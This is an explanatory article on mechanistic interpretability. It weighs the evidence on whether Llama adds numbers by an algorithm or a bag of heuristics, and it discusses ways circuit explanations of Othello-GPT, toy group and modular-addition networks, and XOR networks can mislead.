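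Next, they patched between tasks by running the prompt "6 + 8 =" and copying the part of the internal state that held the sum, 14, into an unrelated question about months. If Llama answers such questions by adding ordinary numbers, the answer should become February. At layer 18, the patch gave the expected answer about as often as Llama answers months questions correctly without patching. For weekdays and hours, it did so at least 40 percent of the time.

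In the reverse patch, which is more revealing, the researchers copied the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and Llama tended to output 14. A position on a twelve-month circle couldn't have produced this, because 2 and 14 are at the same place on it. Llama also distinguished 3 from 15, although both stand for March. The patch gave the expected sum in more than 60 percent of cases, counting those where the output was exactly 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14.

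Feucht and colleagues then looked for neurons in layer 18 that write mainly to the directions holding the sum. They found 28, about 0.2 percent of the layer's neurons. The table shows Llama's accuracy with these neurons switched off, and with all the other neurons in the layer's MLP switched off instead. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers only questions that go forward by at most one full cycle.

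| Task | Unchanged | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 in layer 18's MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |

The 86 percent shows that the rest of this MLP contributes little to addition. It does not measure what the 28 neurons can do alone, because all the other layers kept working in both tests.

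The 28 neurons fall into groups whose activity rises and falls as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group writes to Fourier features of the same period. In the group with period 5, for example, each neuron pushes the internal state toward a different point on a circle. For 18 + 4, the combined push is toward the point for 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. The group with period 2 has only two neurons, one for even sums and one for odd sums. Switching off both shifts some probability to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

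All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle. This may be why some patched sums came out 100 too high. Because these circles alone can't distinguish 14 from 114, Llama must also use something else when it adds 60 and 54. When the researchers kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the extra errors were on sums of two large numbers. They suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

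Other parts of the account are also incomplete. The researchers identified the 28 neurons using a cutoff they chose by eye. When they tried to steer Llama to a different sum by changing only the Fourier features, they had to make the features ten times their normal size, and the output still barely changed on some prompts. For weekdays, the patched sums were consistently off by four, and they can't fully explain why. They studied only this model and didn't investigate how it converts 14 to February.

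### Correct sums behind wrong months

That conversion seems to cause many of Llama's mistakes. It answered every months question correctly for sums up to 12, which need no conversion. Its accuracy fell to 68 percent for sums from 13 to 24 and 31 percent for sums from 25 to 36, although it adds numbers of that size easily.

Llama got "twenty months after October" wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues patched its internal state from that question into an ordinary sum, the output was 30, the correct sum of 20 and 10 (October is month 10). Across all the months questions that Llama answered wrongly, patching recovered the correct sum in 63 percent of interventions. That is close to the rate for months questions overall, so the addition step seems to work about as well when the final answer is wrong as when it is right.

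Llama's accuracy falls as the numbers grow, but the fault appears to lie in a step after the addition. Someone who tested only the answers would miss this and might conclude that Llama has only patchy rules for adding. In plain sums, however, Nikankin and colleagues place the fault in the addition itself, where the right answer gets too little support.

Wen and colleagues report a similar result in Qwen3-4B. When the model wrote a wrong digit, they could use probes to decode both that digit and the correct one from the same internal state. Feucht and colleagues' result is stronger evidence that the right number was available, because Llama turned the patched state into the correct sum, whereas a probe may do some of the calculation itself.

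### One neuron, two descriptions

A neuron that responds when a sum ends in 4 is a heuristic by itself, like the last-digit rule in the example of 47 + 26. But ten such neurons, one for each last digit, give the last digit of any sum, and together with neurons that track the sum's size they give the whole answer. Whether we call the first neuron a heuristic or part of a general algorithm therefore depends on how many of the others we look at.

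The two teams' methods can give the same neuron different labels. For example, a neuron's activity might follow a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 4. Its activity would be 1 for sums ending in 4, 0.81 for sums ending in 3 or 5, and −1 for sums ending in 9. The tenth of prompts that activate it most would be exactly those whose sums end in 4, so Nikankin and colleagues' program would match it to that digit pattern, while Feucht and colleagues would put it in the group with period 10.

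For neurons that directly promote results, the program also multiplies the neuron's activity by its effect on the score of the right answer. If that effect followed the same wave, the product would peak at sums ending in 4 and in 9, because at 9 both values are negative and their product is positive. The program would then match the neuron to "remainder 4 when divided by 5", which would still count as a heuristic.

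More generally, any rule that depends only on the last digit is a sum of waves whose periods divide evenly into 10, such as 10, 5 and 2 (and possibly 10/3 and 5/2). A list of last-digit rules and a set of Fourier features can therefore be two ways of writing the same function. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Llama uses Fourier features but consider them only part of a more complicated mechanism.

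Nikankin and colleagues found no neurons that matched a remainder for any divisor of 16 or more, but Feucht and colleagues report neurons with periods of 20 and 50. Noise could explain the discrepancy. A wave with period 20 is still at 95 percent of its full height one step away from its peak, so a little noise could keep the neuron from matching any single remainder.

Lindsey and colleagues found two parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. Their account falls between these levels of description. The last-digit path serves the same function as the circle with period 10, and the rough-size path serves the same function as the longer periods.

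### Numbers on a helix

Different versions of Llama can't explain the whole disagreement. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found evidence of an algorithm in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two models in which Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics. The version difference may explain part of it, since Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are separate releases, and small networks trained in nearly the same way can end up with different mechanisms.

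Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that these models and Llama 3.1 8B store each number on a generalized helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line represents the number's size, and the circles represent its remainders when divided by those periods. On their account, a model adds two numbers by combining their helices into a helix for the sum, then reading the answer from it.

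To test this in GPT-J, they replaced the internal state for one of the numbers with a reconstruction from a fitted helix with only nine components. At the best layer, this raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real internal state and 3.1 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the helix isn't so flexible that it would fit any data.

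The helix shows how a model stores numbers, but not how it adds them. A heuristic that checks whether a number is even could use the circle with period 2, and one that checks whether a number falls in a range could use the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark's stronger evidence for an algorithm comes from the state at the last position, where a helix for the sum reproduces much of what the model uses to answer. But many separate rules could together produce a state on the same helix.

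The studies also used different ranges of numbers. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of sums right when Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99, but 23 percent when Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300. Different prompts may explain some of this gap, but Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so a procedure that works below 100 may not work for larger numbers.

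| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Feucht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Operations | All four | Mainly addition | Addition, including dates and times |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 1 to 100 for plain sums |
| Main location | Second half of the network | Layers 9 to 27 of GPT-J | Layer 18 |
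| Unit of description | Single neurons | Helices | Groups of neurons with the same period |
| Verdict | Bag of heuristics | Trigonometric algorithm | General base-10 addition |

The choice of operations also affects the verdict. In Llama 3 8B, roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and multiplication needed 20 attention heads, while each of the other operations needed 6. The same model might use an algorithm for addition and heuristics for multiplication.

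### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

If a network has one procedure for adding, it should use that procedure however someone phrases the problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for arithmetic neurons in three Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and found a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats.

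Llama 3 8B sometimes solved a problem in one format and failed in another. In those cases, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share a circuit and that failures come from the state of its neurons. The first conclusion is well supported. The repair is weaker evidence for the second, because the successful run had already computed the answer, and the copied neurons, which are in the second half of the network, probably carried that answer.

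The shared neurons' labels also changed between formats more than one would expect if each neuron had a fixed rule. Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons separately for each format, using Nikankin and colleagues' method. On average, only 31 percent of the neurons got exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though 54 percent did for addition. A neuron's labels usually overlapped across formats, and a neuron near the 60 percent threshold could easily gain or lose a label by chance. Still, the changes are another reason to treat the labels as rough summaries of what the neurons do.

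### How far the verdicts conflict

In both accounts of Llama, the answer comes mostly from adding up the contributions of a small share of neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern. The accounts differ on whether the neurons' rules are related. Nikankin and colleagues describe them as unrelated heuristics, each memorized. Feucht and colleagues found groups of neurons that share a period and whose contributions add up to the right position on a circle, which would be a strange coincidence if the rules were unrelated.

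Feucht and colleagues' description of addition in layer 18 is therefore the better one. The mechanism has two of the marks of an algorithm, since it computes an intermediate result, such as 14, that later steps use, and the same neurons handle several tasks. But it isn't a general algorithm, because Llama 3.1 8B gets about 5 percent of sums wrong even with numbers up to 100. The model seems to run an approximate version of a short procedure. Feucht and colleagues didn't study multiplication or division, so their findings don't affect Nikankin and colleagues' verdict on those operations.

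A replacement experiment could settle the question for addition. Researchers could record the activity of the important neurons in the second half of Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers up to 50. They would use the recordings to build two sets of formulas. In one, each neuron follows its own heuristic, such as a range or a digit pattern. In the other, all neurons with the same period follow the same wave and differ only in where it peaks and how high. They would then replace the neurons' real activity with the values from each set of formulas in turn, on sums of numbers from 51 to 100.

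Sums up to 100 cover a full cycle of every period that Feucht and colleagues found, so the waves make definite predictions for larger sums, whereas a heuristic for results between 50 and 80 implies nothing about results between 150 and 180. If the waves kept accuracy near 95 percent on larger sums, one short description would cover both ranges. If they failed, and new heuristics fitted to the larger numbers succeeded, the case for a bag of heuristics would be much stronger. The waves might also determine only the last digits, while separate rules determine the size. Nanda and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced neurons with formulas, but they didn't test a new range.

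The experiment wouldn't show what happens with longer numbers, which Llama splits into several tokens. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) studied this in Gemma 2 2B, using numbers of one to eight digits. Which attention heads mattered depended on whether the two numbers had the same length, one had a single digit, or neither was true. Sun, Sun and Shepard conclude that the model switches between algorithms. But they patched only attention heads, which fetch digits from positions that change with the numbers' lengths. The same neurons might still do the adding in all three cases, so it would be worth checking whether Llama's 28 neurons also add the pieces of longer numbers.

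### The board inside Othello-GPT

The same question arises for Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on a game whose rules are completely known. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The network has 8 layers and 25 million parameters. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares, without the board positions.

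Othello-GPT keeps an internal record of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount how researchers found it. Simple probes for whether each square was black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 percent of the time. Probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were more than 99 percent accurate from the end of the fourth layer. This makes sense because which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is.

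Nanda stresses in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that probes alone are far from conclusive. But when researchers edited the network's activations so that the probes decoded a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the new board.

A correct record of the board doesn't show how the network computed it. In July 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager argued on LessWrong that the network uses many local rules. For example, one neuron in an early layer seems to apply this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule checks whether squares are occupied but not by whom, so it sometimes marks squares wrongly, and later layers correct the record. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm, but their best guess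 was that it uses a bag of independent heuristics.

### One rule in 1,036 places

The network has to work out the board and then find the legal moves on it. For the second step, Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each tied to particular squares. They found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect most of these patterns almost perfectly. So many separate patterns look like a very large bag of heuristics.

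But one rule generates the whole list: a pattern starts at an empty square, runs in a straight line over one or more of the opponent's discs, and ends at one of the player's own. A row of eight squares has 21 places for such a pattern in each direction, so the eight rows and eight columns give 16 × 42 = 672 patterns. The diagonals, which vary in length, give another 364, for a total of 1,036.

The rules for finding legal moves therefore look like an algorithm run in parallel, not a set of heuristics. The network has to apply the same rule to the whole board at once, and separate neurons for separate squares are a natural way to do that. But its version is imperfect because some patterns have no neuron that detects them cleanly.

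Singh and colleagues extended this work by fitting each neuron with a small decision tree that predicts its activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

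They also switched off, for each square, the neurons that respond to one pattern that makes a move there legal. They then compared positions where that pattern applied with positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. Excluding squares near the center, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 percent of the positions where the pattern applied and 8 percent of the others. The neurons therefore do roughly what their trees describe, but other mechanisms must also support the move, because it kept more than a tenth of its probability in most positions.

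### Reconstructing the board

Working out the board is the harder part, and the evidence about it is weaker. A programmer would replay the game one move at a time, flipping discs after each move. That can take 60 steps in sequence, but the network has only 8 layers, so it needs a faster method or an approximate one.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, the write-up of a bachelor's thesis, proposes one way the model might compute the board. Attention heads copy each square's color from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. The MLPs then only have to place the new disc and flip the trapped ones. This account of the heads predicted the color they wrote for 82 percent of occupied squares, and the author calls it a rough approximation.

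The author also tested whether individual neurons flip discs by simple rules, each specifying a square, a direction and a number of discs. For each move, the author identified the neurons that matched the rules that applied and replaced the activity of all the others with their averages. If the matching neurons do the flipping, the right discs should still have flipped in the network's record. But the results were no better than when the author replaced every neuron's activity with its average, except in later layers, where many more neurons matched and so kept their original activity.

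The thesis calls this mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. "Mild" seems right, because the experiment covered one family of rules and used a loose criterion for matching neurons to them, and the author mentions a possible bug in the code. The result also doesn't contradict Singh and colleagues, whose clearest results concern layers 5 and 6, where the network finds legal moves. They suggest that earlier layers build the board in a more distributed way, which simple rules for single neurons would capture poorly.

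The network's errors fit this picture. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves. It is low at first but grows during the game, reaching 7.1 percent at move 58. The network's single most likely move is still almost always legal. In the thesis, it was illegal only 0.007 percent of the time. The thesis also reports that each layer's record of the board is accurate up to some point in the game and then gets worse.

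Rules that are only usually right would produce this pattern, because a longer game gives them more chances to go wrong. An exact procedure that runs out of layers would produce it too, like the shuffle-tracking networks that failed beyond a certain length, so we can't tell from the errors alone which of the two the network uses.

A more direct test would use the symmetry of the board. The rule about A4, B4 and C4 should have counterparts in other rows, in columns and in the opposite direction. Researchers could look for neurons that apply these counterparts and make the same mistake about who owns the discs. If most of the counterparts exist, one short description would generate the rules for reconstructing the board, as one does for the 1,036 patterns. If each region of the board has its own shortcuts instead, "bag of heuristics" would be the right name for this half of the network.

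## How an internal explanation can be wrong

The rival accounts of addition in Llama both rest on careful experiments, and the model is too large for anyone to check every part of it. But researchers have also published conflicting explanations of networks small enough that they could examine every weight and try every input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. It is easier to see how that happens in the small networks, because later researchers could find what an explanation had missed.

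### Two algorithms for one small network

One dispute concerns networks that combine two shuffles of five objects into a single shuffle. The task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and the networks have just one hidden layer.

*A Toy Model of Universality*, by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda, proposes that such a network multiplies matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. To score a candidate answer, the network would multiply this combined matrix by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when the candidate is right, because undoing the right answer puts every object back where it started. The trigonometric method for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix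 is a rotation.

The evidence looked strong. The formula accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and keeping only the part of the scores it predicted cut the loss by 70 percent. Chughtai and colleagues also reported extracting the product matrices from the neurons' activity.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design. They found neurons that check where a single object ends up, but no sign of matrix multiplication except in a trivial one-number form that tracks parity.

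Suppose a neuron checks whether the object that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. The first shuffle moves the object to one of the five places, which the neuron represents, in order, as −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The second shuffle moves the contents of one place to place 1, and the neuron represents that place by the same number with the opposite sign. If the first shuffle moves the object to place 2 (−2) and the second moves the contents of place 2 to place 1 (+2), the numbers cancel, so the object has reached place 1. If the second shuffle instead moves the contents of place 4 to place 1 (−2), the total is −4, and the object is somewhere else.

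These neurons output only positive totals, so this one would miss the −4, but a partner with the signs reversed would catch it. There are 25 combinations of starting and final place, and 25 such checks identify the combined shuffle exactly. (The set of shuffles that pass one check is an example of what mathematicians call a coset.)

Stander and colleagues argue that much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own account equally well. For example, the number of checks on which a candidate agrees with the right answer correlates with the matrix formula's score. They also made the neurons respond to the size of a total regardless of its sign, which should help if the neurons work by cancellation, and the loss fell while accuracy stayed perfect. Reversing the signs for one shuffle reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing them for both had no effect.

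*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation was known not to fit. The results went in the same direction as before. Passing the interventions was therefore weak evidence for the explanation, although they could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues conclude that both teams had found real properties of the neurons without working out how the neurons combine. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, much as shuffles rearrange objects, and each neuron works with a pair of these vectors. They prove that any neuron with both of the earlier properties has this structure. Their account also explains something the first paper had left open, why networks learn one family of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The smallest complete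 circuit needs 25 neurons for the common family and 100 for the rare one.

A reader of only one of the first two papers would have had little reason to doubt its explanation. With any such explanation, it helps to ask which result a specific rival explanation would have predicted differently. It also helps to run the same experiment on a network where the explanation being tested is known to be false, as Wu and colleagues did.

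### The Clock and the Pizza

A similar dispute exists over modular addition, which seemed to be the clearest case of a recovered algorithm. Nanda and colleagues described a network that adds two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places both numbers on a circle, but then takes their midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the center, so the network can find the sum by identifying that line.

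This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines cross, so nothing distinguishes a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the numbers get farther apart, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. With one circle, the scores for the right answer are:

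| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Zhong and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 59. In a transformer with constant attention, the output scores followed the Pizza pattern. The network used several circles, which partly compensated for one another's weak spots. It got 32.8 percent of sums right with only one circle left and 91.4 percent with three.

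When the researchers isolated single circles in this network, the Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in its scores. The incorrect Clock formula still explained 75 percent. A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula might well have taken 75 percent as a reasonable match with some noise.

A standard transformer, whose attention could vary, looked like a Clock. But in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined whole groups of neurons with the same frequency in the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the filled disc expected of a Pizza. The supposed Clock also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which was meant to identify a Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in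 theory but doesn't arise naturally.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both methods as versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. On their account, the neurons at each frequency are less exact than a remainder. They mark a band of candidates that includes the right answer, and only the right answer lies in the middle of every band. They predict that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained closely matched this prediction.

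The standard transformer and the one with constant attention still scored very differently on Zhong and colleagues' tests, so whether they run "the same algorithm" depends partly on how much detail the description includes. Each of these accounts describes one short procedure, so the finding that such networks run an algorithm still holds. The middle step, where the two angles become one, is in doubt. That step matters for reliability because a Pizza with too few circles would fail on particular pairs of numbers and a Clock wouldn't.

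### Thousands of perfect explanations for XOR

The logical operation XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same answers but different intermediate results, so it seems that looking inside a network should show which one it uses.

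Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, exhaustively searched a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, for circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They found 85. On average, they could label the neurons in each circuit as logical operations consistent with their activity in 536 ways, or about 45,500 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that responded to patching as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways in total.

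XOR has many valid explanations partly because it has only four combinations of inputs, which gives an explanation few chances to be wrong. Networks trained on several logical operations at once had fewer valid explanations. But the number rose with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labeled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

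*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone reproduces the network's output for every input, and so does B alone, and the two explanations are equally simple. Intervening on one component at a time exposes the mistake of leaving the other out. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that leaves out B predicts 0.

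There is evidence of the same problem in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is a problem for reliability research, which often focuses on the uncertain cases.

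Researchers' choices in the analysis also affect which circuit they find. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven defensible choices and finds that the resulting circuits aren't functionally interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is more reassuring because, as its title suggests, it treats structurally different circuits as possible versions of a single mechanism.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but make identical predictions. This is a good reply when the rival explanations agree about every input that matters. But explanations that agree on all tested inputs may still disagree on untested ones, where an explanation is most valuable. Someone with several explanations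 could therefore work out what each implies for untested inputs. If they all imply the same answers, it doesn't matter much which one is right.

### When the mapping does the computing

Researchers use patching experiments to match a network to an algorithm. Because the network may spread an intermediate result, such as a carry, over many neurons, they first train a mapping that rewrites its internal state in new coordinates, with one group of coordinates for each intermediate result. They then swap the values in one group between two inputs, convert the state back and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would.

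The mapping is usually linear, so it can rotate the state but can't do much computing. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this limit, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the task, given a few assumptions, most importantly that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input. A complicated enough mapping can then encode what the algorithm would answer after each swap and convert the state into one that produces that answer.

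The experiments used a task in which a sentence introduces two people and describes one giving something to the other, and the model must supply the recipient's name. The candidate algorithm first works out the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, the patching results matched this algorithm 100 percent of the time in untrained language models with random weights. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model.

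Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists. The mapping it constructs is an extreme case of overfitting, and nothing guarantees that training would find one that works on new inputs. However, the mappings in their experiments did work on held-out examples, so the worry isn't only theoretical.

The usual defense is to allow only linear mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found an intermediate result stored nonlinearly in a pretrained large language model, so this restriction may rule out few correct explanations. But researchers have mostly searched with linear tools, which would tend to miss such cases, and small recurrent networks do store some sequences nonlinearly. An easy safeguard is to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network, because if the algorithm seems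 to appear there too, the mapping is supplying it.

### What 96 percent faithfulness leaves out

A high average faithfulness can hide prompts on which a circuit doesn't explain the network's behavior at all. Suppose a circuit has an average faithfulness of 0.96 over 1,000 prompts. It might preserve 96 percent of the network's performance on every prompt, or it might preserve all of it on 960 prompts and none on the other 40, because the network handles those 40 in some way that the circuit leaves out.

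If the network itself gets 99.9 percent of such prompts right, the prompts that the circuit doesn't cover are forty times as common as the network's mistakes, so every mistake could fall among them. Entirely missing a rarer mechanism lowers the average by only 0.001 if the network uses that mechanism on one prompt in 1,000.

The problem is worse if researchers keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly. They often have a good reason, since it is hard to trace how a model computes an answer that it doesn't give. But the circuit's faithfulness on those prompts is not evidence about how the model produces wrong answers. If the circuit gives the right answer to a prompt that the full network gets wrong, it is unfaithful on that prompt.

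Two papers give reason to expect a lot of variation behind these averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that the effect of a single connection varies widely from input to input, and that circuits found in the same model can have little in common when the data is resampled. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes similar instability when researchers swap their examples for others with the same meaning.

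To support claims about rare failures, a study should therefore report the lowest faithfulness scores as well as the mean, and break all the scores down by type of input. For addition, that might mean scoring sums with long chains of carries separately. The study should also include the model's wrong answers and check whether the circuit alone makes the same mistakes.

### Waking a dormant pathway

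Patching can also create the effect it seems to reveal. For example, part of a network's state might consist of two numbers, u and v. The input sets u to 1 or −1, but nothing later in the network uses u. Changing v would change the answer, but v stays at 0 on every ordinary input, and the network gets its answer in another way.

A researcher looking for the direction that carries the input might try the diagonal, along which u and v change by equal amounts. Copying the diagonal part of the state from an input with u = −1 into one with u = 1 changes the state from (1, 0) to (0, −1). The answer changes because moving v activates a pathway that is always idle in normal use. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the diagonal carries the information the network uses.

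Two checks would expose this. Patching u or v alone has no effect, which is suspicious if their combination is supposed to matter. Comparing the patched state, (0, −1), with the states that ordinary inputs produce would show that it is unlike any of them.

Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against methods that search for directions to patch. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of one such method replied that its explanations still allow people to predict and manipulate the network. That is enough for steering a model, but an argument about reliability requires knowing what the model does when nobody is patching it.

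### Simplified copies and misleading parts

To understand a complicated network, researchers often study a simplified version, for example by keeping only the directions in which its internal state varies most. If they measure that variation on short inputs, a direction that matters only for long ones will look like noise, and the simplification will discard it. The simplified network will then match the original on short inputs and diverge on long ones. *Certified Circuits* cites work by Friedman and colleagues on this kind of illusion, in which an explanation looks faithful on the data used to find it but fails to generalize. The remedy is to compare the two networks on inputs that played no part in the simplification, including inputs of a different kind. (Ablation can have the same problem, with effects that differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.)

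The mistakes so far have mostly involved seeing an algorithm that isn't there, or seeing the wrong one. Looking at one component at a time can also lead someone to miss an algorithm that is there. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that process nested brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" isn't. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets and check each closing bracket against the latest one. One would therefore expect attention to focus on the last unmatched bracket, as some earlier researchers had seen.

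In these experiments, networks with at least 97 percent accuracy typically didn't show it. Wen and colleagues prove that they don't need to. For the simple two-layer transformers they analyze, the essential condition is that a matched pair of brackets cancels out and doesn't affect later predictions. Attention spread evenly over all the brackets can satisfy this condition. Adding a training penalty that encouraged this cancellation improved the networks' performance on longer inputs.

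A messy attention pattern is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on heuristics. Inserting extra matched pairs and seeing whether the predictions change would be better here, because that tests what the whole network must do.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

The strictest check so far is to use an explanation to prove something about the network. According to Wu and colleagues, Jason Gross and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using networks that find the largest of four numbers. The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and calculates what share of all possible inputs the network is guaranteed to get right. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can lower the guaranteed share but can't raise it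 above the share the network actually gets right.

Without any explanation, the program can either try every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time, or do no work and guarantee only that the accuracy is at least 0 percent. A good explanation should let the program guarantee a figure close to the true accuracy in much less time than trying every input. Each run of the program can be written out as a formal proof, so a faster program means a shorter proof.

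For the networks that combine shuffles, Wu and colleagues' program works in three steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the runner-up's. Because of the explanation's symmetry, one input is enough to establish this lead for all 14,400.
2. For each input, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones in a wrong answer's favor.
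3. It counts the inputs for which the lead is greater than that limit.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the program, and the lead in the real network can differ from that by at most 3, the network must also get that input right. If the lead can differ by 6, the program can't guarantee that the network answers correctly, even if it does.

The researchers trained 100 networks, essentially all of which were perfect when tested on every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of them, and the program ran about three times as fast as exhaustive testing (0.75 seconds compared with 2.20). The coset explanation gave no accuracy guarantee for any network, although it had passed its ablation and intervention tests.

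For another 45 networks, the program's guarantee was zero because some lacked neurons that the explanation required, and in others a quantity that should have been constant varied. Wu and colleagues say they found these gaps only because the proofs failed.

However, a failed proof doesn't refute an explanation. The program has to use worst-case assumptions for everything the explanation leaves open, and some of those may be needlessly pessimistic. Interventions are better at refuting explanations, so it makes sense to use both proofs and interventions.

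A proof also avoids the problem with averages, because it considers every input in the domain and identifies those it gives no guarantee for. But these networks are tiny, each trained on a single mathematical task, and trying every input takes about two seconds. Even for Llama, someone could run all million sums of two numbers with up to three digits. A proof would be much more useful for 20-digit sums, which nobody can test exhaustively. It would also be much harder to produce, since the program would have to put a bound on the effect of everything else in a model with billions of weights.

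### Comparing two models without explaining either

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one point in its training. Even a retrained copy of that model can use a different mechanism, but repeating the whole analysis for every new model would take a great deal of work.

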